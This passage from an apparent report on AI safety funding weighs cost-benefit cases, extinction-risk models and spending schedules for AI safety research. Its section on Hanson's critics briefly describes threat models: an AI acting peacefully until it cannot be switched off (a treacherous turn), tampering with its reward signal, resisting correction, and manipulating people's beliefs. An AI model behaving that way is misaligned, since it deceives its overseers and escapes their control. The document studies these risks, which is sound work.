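In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also leave out future generations, but they start from a list of measures a government could fund against nuclear war, pandemics and AI risks. The measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring waste water for new germs, arms-control work, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect the full list to cost the US less than $400 billion over ten years.

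They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for the three dangers, they calculate a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one. The case for paying then runs as follows:

1. The programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, so the programme saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
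3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the value to $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

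These inputs are cautious except for the 0.1 percentage points, which they defend only as a low bar. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that match present evidence, and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. This estimate is a judgment about tractability, like Jones's φ and ξ, but readers can assess it more easily because it refers to a list of actual measures.

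Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for work on AI over the decade, about 3% of the costs they itemise, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which makes it much easier to justify than spending 1% of GDP.

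Shulman and Thornley prefer this cost-benefit argument to one based on the size of the future, partly because the latter would demand too much of governments. If the loss of all future generations outweighed everything else, governments should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that even people who care greatly about the far future should ask governments only for what passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because this would remove almost as much of the risk as the more demanding policy. Governments could also fund projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, to the extent that citizens want to pay for them.

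### Sensitivity to risk aversion

Advanced AI might also make people much richer. How far this offsets the danger depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare a future without an AI takeover, in which the economy grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI runs the economy and growth may reach 30% a year. They use "takeover" to include cases that turn out well because the AI's goals agree with human welfare. They ask what chance of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for the faster growth.

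The number θ measures risk aversion. When θ is 1, each doubling of consumption is as valuable as the last, but when θ is above 1, each doubling adds less and there is a limit to how good life can get. A planner with a high θ therefore sees little benefit in enormous wealth compared with the loss from extinction. The middle column below gives the results for a discount rate of 3%.

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Recalculated with subsistence at $1,000 a year |
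|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, and conclude that the planner would reject AI unless it was almost completely safe. Lashkari infers a θ of only about 0.3 to 0.8 from the way the value of a statistical life rises with income, which would lead the planner to the opposite decision.

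The right-hand column shows that the result also depends on an assumption about subsistence. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. When θ is above 1, this assumption places the value of life today very close to its ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing. If subsistence costs $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk at a θ of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 9%. A planner with that limit is still cautious but would accept many of the risk levels that experts estimate.

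They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. With a θ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because the economy is growing by 30% a year, so the sacrifice amounts to reaching each level of consumption about seven years later. The figure is a poor guide to what people should give up now, when growth is slow.

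Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety. Their model supports placing a high value on avoiding extinction, but it assumes a payment that buys complete safety. It doesn't include an estimate of how much risk a real research budget would remove.

### Adding future generations

Jones's answer nearly doubles when he counts one future generation, and people who care about the far future often want to count thousands. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that counting so many does not work if extinction risk stays high. He set out the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward*, building on a model by Ord.

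Suppose each century that humanity survives has value v, and each century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is:

**v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone:

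1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. If humanity survives it, the expected value is v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for the later ones, which adds up to v ÷ r.
3. The programme is therefore worth fr × v ÷ r, which equals **fv**.

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk makes the programme more likely to save humanity, but it also means humanity has a shorter expected future afterwards. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, however long the future could have been.

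The comparison is worse for pessimists if researchers can reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction. Reducing it by a tenth of a point is worth 0.001 × v ÷ r, which is a hundred times more when the risk r is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

Thorstad also considers a case in which later centuries become more valuable, for example because populations grow. If value rises in proportion to the number of centuries, the programme is worth fv ÷ r, where f is the fraction of this century's risk it removes, v is the value of this century and r is the risk per century. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth half a century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 50 centuries. If v is constant and the risk is 20%, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

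The work can still be important. Cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, would save an expected 16 million of the people alive today, and Thorstad accepts that some projects may be worth funding for such benefits alone. His result is a problem for people who combine high estimates of risk with the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty.

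### A temporary period of danger

Those people usually reply that the risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through a dangerous period, often called the time of perils. Surviving this century would then give access to a long and safe future. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk per century afterwards is q, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

**fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − q) ÷ q**

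The part before the plus sign is at most v. The rest can be very large, but only if N is small and q is tiny. The table gives the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

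Thorstad argues that a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should do almost anything to survive the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, the person would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would be better off enjoying the time that remained.

Thorstad is sceptical that the danger will end soon. People who think risk is high usually point to new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. People may become wiser, but he finds that the arguments for this lack detail. If the world's countries united, decision-makers would be responsible for at most about 20 times as many people as a large country has now, which is too small an increase to explain a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01%. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence.

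Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more promising. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. But he objects that this model ties risk to consumption, while the dangers that worry most pessimists come from technology. Countries may also spend too little because each would prefer others to pay.

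AI may fit the idea of a temporary danger better than other technologies. Much of the risk comes from a transition that may happen only once, when AI systems become too powerful for people to overrule. If those systems have good goals, they could help prevent pandemics, nuclear war and the creation of more dangerous AI. Bostrom has suggested that a single authority with advanced AI could manage all remaining existential risks. Thorstad mentions this argument but sets it aside because it depends on difficult questions about AI.

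The timing in this reply is plausible. If transformative AI arrives in the next few decades, the transition will probably be over within a century or two. The assumption that later risk will be very low is harder to defend. Growiec and Prettner describe how an AI with good goals could still cause extinction decades later, for example if its goals changed as it improved itself or it resisted correction after people discovered a mistake. They also note that advanced AI could increase other dangers by designing pathogens. If the later risk were 1% per century, the programme in the table would be worth at most two centuries, which is valuable but not astronomical.

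The possibility of a safe future affects the programme's value even if that future is uncertain. A 10% chance that the danger lasts one century and the later risk is 0.01% would by itself make the programme worth 20 centuries. But the argument then depends on a small probability of a very large benefit, and many people reject that kind of reasoning. The cost-benefit case for people alive today does not rely on it.

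### Present spending and the value of the next dollar

Actual spending is much smaller than any recommended total. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and that about 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022. They also cite a 2024 estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023.

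The field has grown since then, and totals for recent years are less certain. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold (three orders of magnitude, or OOMs). The post takes $290 billion a year as the lower end of Jones's range, so a shortfall that large implies current spending below $290 million a year. A pseudonymous forum post is weak evidence for a global total. Any total also depends on how much of AI companies' work on product reliability counts as safety research.

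Even if spending had risen a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion a year, it would still be less than 2% of the $310 billion that Jones recommends, so the comparison does not require a precise figure for current spending. Gilson quotes Jones as saying the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

A gap of this size does not show how much good another dollar would do. That depends on how much spending lowers the risk, and writers assume different reductions from $1 billion. If a life is valued at $10 million, $1 billion has to save 100 American lives in expectation to be worth its cost to the US.

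| Basis | Fall in risk per $1 billion | American lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, first $1 billion | About 1 in 8 million | About 40 |
| Shulman and Thornley's whole programme, on average | 1 in 400,000 | About 450 |
| The conservative estimate that Kosonen uses for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | About 3,400 |

The assumptions differ by a factor of about 80, and spending $1 billion passes the test under two of them but fails under the third. They differ partly because Jones assumes an initial risk of only 1% and part of Shulman and Thornley's programme addresses other dangers, but mainly because nobody has measured how much safety research affects the risk. Better evidence about that would help more in deciding how much to spend than a more accurate value of life or discount rate.

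The value of an extra dollar also depends on how much is already being spent. In Jones's formula, that value barely changes at first, so the first billion dollars does about as much as the hundredth. But if results rise with the logarithm of spending, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, an extra dollar does 100 times as much when the field spends $100 million a year as when it spends $10 billion. Both levels could be far below the justified total, but the case for giving would be much stronger at the lower one.

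Funding may also grow faster than the number of people and projects that can use it. Raising a field's budget from millions to hundreds of billions within a year would mostly raise salaries, because training researchers takes years. For this reason, Shulman and Thornley's modest $10 billion for AI looks more realistic as a research budget. Larger sums could pay for computing power for experiments or compensate companies for slower development, but each use needs its own estimate of what it would achieve.

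The answer also depends on who pays. A government can count the benefit to all its citizens, while an AI company that slows down bears the cost alone but shares the safety benefit with its competitors. Jones compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to keep racing whatever the others do, and suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. A private donor with $1 million to give has a narrower decision, which depends on what the best unfunded project would achieve and whether someone else would soon fund it anyway.

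## Whether to do the research now or later

A funder who has decided how much AI safety research is worth must still decide when to pay for it. The money could fund research this year, or be invested to fund more research later, when people know more about the systems they are trying to make safe. The severity argument depends on the timing because it assumes that work done now adds something that later work would not.

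### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, assumes that AI will spread much as energy and transport technologies did. Many competing firms will sell systems of similar ability, the systems will improve gradually, and people will mostly deal with problems as they appear. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs will mainly help or harm people through roles that humans fill today, such as supplier, employee or soldier. Competition limits the harm in these roles now, since a mistreated worker can change employers, and it should limit the harm from AIs too.
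2. Losing control of an AI resembles a problem that people already handle. If an AI stopped sending taxis to passengers, the taxi firm would notice quickly and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole firm or army could do more damage, but so can human managers and generals, and societies have ways to prevent coups.
3. Engineers have usually learned to control a system by studying in detail how it does concrete tasks. Nobody can do this for systems that do not exist yet.
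4. Money invested now will pay for far more analysis later.

The last two steps are the case for delay. $1 million invested at a real return of 5% a year becomes about $2.65 million in 20 years, and the researchers it then pays would know what kind of AI they were working on.

Hanson allows one exception. If progress is "lumpy", meaning it comes in a few large jumps, one team's breakthrough could produce an AI that overwhelms everything else before anyone has studied a weaker version. Control research would then have to come before the breakthrough. Hanson thinks this unlikely because jumps in narrow areas of technology tend to average out over a field as broad as mental work. He does not mind a few people with small budgets studying the possibility, but he was puzzled that many experts rejected the idea of a sudden jump and still considered the work urgent.

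Hanson had used the same premise to judge how soon human-level AI might arrive. *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, records his view that if progress is not lumpy and nobody knows how much research remains, there is good reason to think human-level AI is more than five years away.

### Replies to Hanson

Alexander had already answered much of this in 2015. One of his replies is that tests on weak systems may be misleading. An AI told to bring about peace might negotiate while humans can still switch it off, and choose a more violent method once they cannot. Bostrom calls such a change the treacherous turn. Alexander draws a comparison with heroin. Evolution gave animals no defence against the drug because, until recently, no animal was clever enough to make it. Similarly, an AI might start tampering with its own reward signal only once it is intelligent enough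 to find that signal, so tests on earlier versions would not reveal the problem.

This is a good reason to have some theory of how advanced systems could fail before relying on tests, but a weaker reason to develop that theory decades ahead, since a theory can also be wrong, especially when there is little evidence to base it on.

Alexander's other main reply is that takeoff may be fast. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or months, nobody would have time to study the first human-level systems before the dangerous ones appeared. Hanson accepts that early work would make sense in that case, so here they disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is.

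Wei Dai (2019), in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, gives four reasons that need no sudden jump:

- **Property.** Humans may be unable to keep what they own once AIs are far more capable, even if many AIs share power.
- **Competition.** Giving an AI human values, and keeping them stable, probably makes it much more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs lack those values, safer ones may never catch up.
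- **Speed.** AIs could take over the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people, leaving little time to solve the problem.
- **Persuasion.** Superintelligent AIs could use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people believe and value. People might need an equally capable AI on their side to protect them.

These are reasons to finish the work before human-level AI arrives, but they do not settle when to start. In the comments, Dai agreed that deciding when to start means judging how hard the problems are, how much warning people will get, and how much their tools will improve in the meantime.

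Hanson answered there that solving a problem depends mostly on total resources, not time, so society could wait for a warning and then spend heavily. Other commenters doubted that money can replace time so easily. Fifty average physicists could not have done Einstein's work, and one person guessed that a software team's output rises only with the logarithm of its size. On that guess, going from 10 programmers to 1,000 would triple the output. Many separate teams might do better if the problem needs one breakthrough that any of them could make.

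Dai also pointed out that money can be saved for later but labour cannot, because a researcher who skips safety work this year does not create an extra researcher for later. The saved money would not help much either if funding became plentiful once the danger was obvious but qualified people remained scarce. Dai added that the safest approaches may depend on solving philosophical problems that take a century, in which case ten years' warning would be far too short. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much once people could examine the actual systems.

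### What AI progress has done to each side

In the same exchange, Hanson wrote that AGI was not "remotely close". Dai had quoted Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within 10 years and a 35% chance within 20. Hanson called these figures crazily extreme and offered to bet against them. Neither deadline has passed, but forecasts have moved a long way towards Christiano's, and Lifland and colleagues now see roughly even odds of such AI before 2028. *My AI Opinions* gives a wider distribution, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Hanson made his own forecast by extending the slow historical trend in jobs lost to automation. That trend has predicted employment fairly well so far, but it did not predict how quickly AI's abilities would grow.

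The record favours Hanson on lumpiness. Several companies have systems of similar ability, and the main measures of progress have risen fairly smoothly. But smooth progress can still be fast. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project expects about 18 months at full speed between an AI that automates software engineering and one that dominates top experts at nearly everything. This is slower than the takeoff of days or months that Alexander feared, and several companies might go through it at the same time. It would still leave very little time to raise money, train people and start a research programme from nothing.

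Researchers now have real failures to examine, so the case for waiting until there is something concrete to study mostly no longer applies. Someone who agreed with Hanson in 2022 that spending should wait for detailed knowledge could reasonably conclude that it is now time to fund the research.

Alexander's record is mixed. One of the problems he thought people could study in 2015 was an AI that seeks its reward signal instead of the result its designers wanted. Versions of this problem now appear in commercial systems, which is evidence that people can foresee broad problems years ahead, but foreseeing this one did not solve it. His worry about misleading tests still applies, because the systems researchers can examine are much weaker than the ones that worry them most.

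### Ord's account of when work is worth most

Hanson and his critics mostly argue about safety research as a whole. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), separates kinds of work, because some are worth more early and others late. He describes five effects:

| Effect | Meaning | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Distant threats are hard to see clearly | Later work | Someone spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe, then learns that regulation mattered more |
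| Course setting | Finding a better direction and switching to it | Earlier work | A movement trains specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills |
| Self-improvement | Lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep | Earlier work | A student takes a degree at the start of a career, not near the end |
| Growth | Using labour now to obtain more labour later | Earlier work | A campaigner recruits people who go on to recruit others |
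| Serial depth | Some steps cannot begin until others are complete | Earlier work | Builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next |

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The early research might address the wrong risk, mainstream researchers might do it anyway, or later tools might make it easy. He thought it equally plausible that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much if done early. Together these guesses would make the best early work more than a hundred times as valuable as the worst, though he had no data for either figure.

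He therefore recommended that people spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do most of the direct research in the following decades. He thought a little direct research should come early, to find out whether the risk was credible, to earn academic respect for the subject, and to keep the movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

This advice depended on how soon advanced AI would arrive. Ord relied on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, that takes about 25 years. One hour becomes only 4.3 hours in eight years, and 1.4 in two. Anyone who expects advanced AI within a few years therefore has reason to put much less weight on growth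 than Ord did, and to worry less about nearsightedness, since those systems will probably resemble today's.

Serial depth was the effect Ord felt least sure about. Examples from business suggested to him that it required starting at most a couple of years ahead. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, implies a longer lead for some work, because new staff need training and policy organisations ideally need years to earn the trust of governments and AI companies. The essay concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. But serial depth can also rule out a project when time is short. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

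### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Ord hoped that someone would build quantitative models of these effects. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built one in 2022 for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence means control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or laws. With their central guesses, the three stocks change like this:

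- **Money:** dM/dt = rM − x − z
- **Research:** dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R
- **Influence:** dI/dt = z^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I

Here x and z are yearly spending on research and on influence, and r is the rate at which savings grow, which starts at 20% a year and declines towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 represent diminishing returns, so doubling the research budget adds only 23% to the yearly gain in research, and doubling the influence budget adds only 15% to the yearly gain in influence. Research loses 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated, while influence loses half in under three years. The factor c(t) is the influence that a unit of spending buys, and it falls as other groups compete for the attention of AI developers.

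Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness. The probability of success if AGI arrives, Q, rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra work achieves little at first, a great deal in the middle and little again near the top. The funder chooses a schedule to maximise:

**Σₜ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t)**

As before, p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives in year t. The last term is a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

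The table shows the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer thought the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. They defined difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which they set at 25% for easy, 10% for medium and 4% for hard. Their text gives slightly different figures in different places for two of the hard cases.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
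|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far away. This is because a funder with too little money to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve can save until it has enough if AGI is decades away, but eight years is too short to do so.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that actual spending was 3% or less. Open Philanthropy, then the field's main funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of the roughly $3 billion they assumed it would eventually spend on it.

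They estimated that the best schedule was usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the growth on the capital. They also compared it with spending a fixed 4% a year, a generous estimate of what funders were spending. The gain over that rate ranged from 1.6%, for a hard problem and a 2050 median, to 39%, for a medium problem and a 2030 median. These gains are relative increases in the discounted chance of success, so a 15% gain would raise the chance from 20% to 23%.

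The model also allows for a late warning, which Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm. If funders learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend 10% of their money in that time, the outcome would be 36% better than with no warning. A year's warning and 20% of the money would make it 56% better. The possibility of an alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so these gains are not clear support for Hanson's plan to wait and then spend heavily. Cook expected money to buy hardly any extra research at the last minute, because only a few people inside the leading company would have the access and skill to do it.

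These results depend on about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted to thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The input for starting capital soon proved badly wrong. It came from an estimate of the wealth available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published. The risk of such losses makes savings worth less than the model assumed, which favours spending sooner.

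In November 2022, Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges for nearly all the inputs and allowed capital to fall. The best fixed spending rate was then 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results still supported the conclusion that funders were spending too little, but the rates of 25% to 35% apply only to someone confident that AGI is close. The model also leaves out research that other people pay for. Cook and Corlouer considered this its biggest weakness, particularly for long timelines, because a funder's own schedule hardly matters if others do most of the research.

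### How much a better forecast is worth

If the schedule depends on the timeline, funders can gain by improving their forecasts. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated this gain by comparing a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one with a median of 2039, taken from Metaculus. A funder who went from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one would do about 40% better by switching to the right schedule (a worked example in the same post gives 35%). Switching after the opposite change, from the short timeline to the medium one, was worth about 20%.

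Correcting the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, and even moving it from 40% to 60% gained little. Forecasting research therefore helps most when it stops someone from being confidently wrong. Cook also noted that actual spending was below the best rate even for the medium timeline, so funders had reason to spend faster whichever forecast they believed.

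### Why Dickens's model gives lower rates

A year earlier, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Michael Dickens, 2021) had presented a simpler model. Once a decade, a funder decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The funder does not know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research will be needed. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise everyone survives, and the funder's remaining money is valued at its logarithm.

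With a median date of 2050, the best spending rate peaked at about 3% a year. With a median only ten years away, it was 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. With a median a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Faster spending was better when timelines were shorter, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, but the best rate never rose above 5%.

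Much of the gap comes from how the two models value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about whether AGI goes well, so any money left when AGI arrives is wasted. Dickens's funder can spend that money on other good things, and so has a reason to hold some back. An earlier draft of Dickens's model gave leftover money no value, and its best schedule spent a much larger part of the budget each decade, in some conditions all of it.

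The models also differ on how the pace of spending affects research. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder loses nothing by waiting and then spending a large sum at once. Cook and Corlouer assume that each year's spending has sharply diminishing returns. With their exponent of 0.3, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as spending $1 billion in a single year. This is a strong reason to start early and spend steadily. Unlike Dickens's model, theirs also includes influence, which becomes more expensive over time.

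Cook and Corlouer are more realistic about the pace of research, since nobody can hire thousands of trained researchers immediately. Leftover money should count for a foundation that also supports other causes, but not for a fund that exists only to make AI safe.

Dickens also applied the model to labour in a reply to a comment. In the model, if people who recruit and train others increase the workforce by 20% a year and the median date is 2050, everyone should build capacity until 2050 and only then start direct research. This plan is a more extreme form of Ord's advice, and it could fail badly if AGI came early.

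### How the forecasts of 2026 would change the schedule

These rates belong to 2021 and 2022, and the forecasts behind them have since moved. A stripped-down version of Cook and Corlouer's model gives a rough idea of the effect. Leave out influence and late warnings, treat every unit of research as equally useful, and assume that AI has the same chance of arriving in each year until it does. The best plan is then to spend a constant share of the remaining fund:

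**Yearly rate = (h + d − ηr) ÷ (1 − η)**

- h is the yearly chance of arrival, which is 0.69 divided by the number of years to the median date.
- d is the discount rate, 0.02.
- r is the growth of savings, 0.085.
- η is the exponent for diminishing returns, 0.3.

If the median is eight years away, h is 0.087 and the rate is 11.6% a year. Such rates assume continuous spending, and the table converts them into the share of the fund spent in the first year.

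| Forecast | Years to the median | Share spent in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 (median 2040) | 18 | 5% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 (median 2047), as seen from 2026 | 21 | 4% |
| *My AI Opinions*, June 2026 (median 2034) | 8 | 11% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 (about even odds before 2028) | 1 | 65% |

The forecasts concern somewhat different capabilities, and the rule is too simple to give reliable spending levels. For a median eight years away, the full model gave 25% to 35%. The differences between rows are more informative. Moving from the 2022 Metaculus forecast to Alexander's more than doubles the first year's spending, and moving to the forecast of Lifland and colleagues multiplies it by about 13.

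Few funders will be certain of one forecast. Under the rule, someone who gives equal weight to the survey and to Lifland and colleagues should spend about 10% of the fund in the first year, which is far closer to the 4% implied by the survey than to the 65% implied by Lifland and colleagues. Because of diminishing returns, spending 65% instead of 10% would buy only about 75% more research that year, and it would leave little for the decades that might follow. The rule probably exaggerates the case for saving, because it treats research as equally useful whether advanced AI arrives early or late, although a late arrival gives other people much longer to do the same work.

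### Saving for the takeoff

A newer case for waiting appears in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026 in which the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss whether large donors should hold most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10-fold to 100-fold by then. AI workers could also replace scarce human staff, including researchers, so a donor could expand a project without hiring people. These reasons for waiting differ from Hanson's, which was that researchers would later have concrete systems to study.

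Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. She recommends 30% to 50%. If the giving were spread evenly from August 2026, when she wrote, donors would give about 1.5% a year under the draft's suggestion and about 9% to 15% a year under hers.

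One of her objections is that other donors' money will grow too. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, enough to provide half of this year's funding. If the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion, other donors with AI shares could be giving $1 trillion a year instead of $100 billion, and the donor would provide 1% of the funding. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* reports that some grantmakers with a similar expectation have already raised their spending this year so that the jump will be less abrupt when new money arrives.

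Carol N also argues that organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust, so money given now creates better opportunities later. MacAskill partly shares this concern, worrying that the argument for saving could fail if good philanthropy depends on step-by-step learning from the world, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. Forethought also considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

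The disagreement is partly about what the money is for. In the comments, Carol N explains that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so he cares more about reaching the best of them than about preventing extinction. Money for that purpose might achieve more once the takeoff has begun, but money meant to prevent an AI takeover has to take effect before one happens.

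Gan models the timing of safety research within the takeoff itself. He supposes that an AI company stops improving its models for a year and moves that computing power to safety research, and asks when in an 18-month takeoff the year should start. An early start produces knowledge that protects every later model. A late start uses stronger models as research tools, but the company has by then already passed through some of the danger. The value of an extra month of research at time t is:

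**m × A − w**

- m is the safety knowledge gained in the month.
- A is the danger still ahead, which that knowledge will reduce.
- w is the danger of running the present model for another month.

Towards the end of the takeoff, A shrinks and w grows, so a month of research is worth less and eventually does more harm than good. Gan starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and finds the best starting month under four assumptions:

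| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 44 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 48 points |

A long wait is best only if stronger models make research more productive and much of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, it gains just three percentage points over starting at once. However, a threefold rise in productivity is small compared with what Forethought expects from AI researchers, and a much larger rise could favour waiting. Gan has no measurements of how productive safety research is, so the size of these effects is a guess.

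*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result without stopping development. In its model, the company instead takes computing power for safety research from its customers, and it should take relatively more near the beginning of the takeoff. The danger ends with the takeoff, so safety knowledge that arrives near the end has little danger left to reduce. Aschenbrenner's economic model implies the opposite pattern, with relatively more spent on safety later.

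## Which arrival dates and which kinds of research to favour

Anyone starting a safety project has to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. A scheme to interest school pupils in AI safety would do almost nothing if advanced AI arrives in 2027, but it might produce senior researchers by 2045. A project can do more good by preparing for a less likely date than for the most likely one, if it would make a bigger difference then.

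### Weighting each date

A date's weight is its probability multiplied by leverage, the expected effect of the work if AI arrives then. A research note that MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote for Forethought in January 2026 splits the leverage of work against AI takeover into two parts, which gives:

**Weight of date t = p(t) × R(t) × V(t)**

- p(t) is the probability that AI arrives at date t.
- R(t) is the number of percentage points by which the work would lower the chance of a takeover.
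- V(t) is the value of the future if no takeover happens.

In terms of the earlier formula for the value of research, R is c × a and V corresponds to L.

Suppose a funder thinks AI has a 35% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 25% chance of arriving around 2035. Grants made now would lower the chance of takeover by 1 point in the first case and by 1.5 points in the second, because the money would have longer to take effect. Suppose also that a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035, which is one of the note's estimates. The weights are:

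- **2027:** 0.35 × 1 × 1 = 0.35
- **2035:** 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.29 = 0.48

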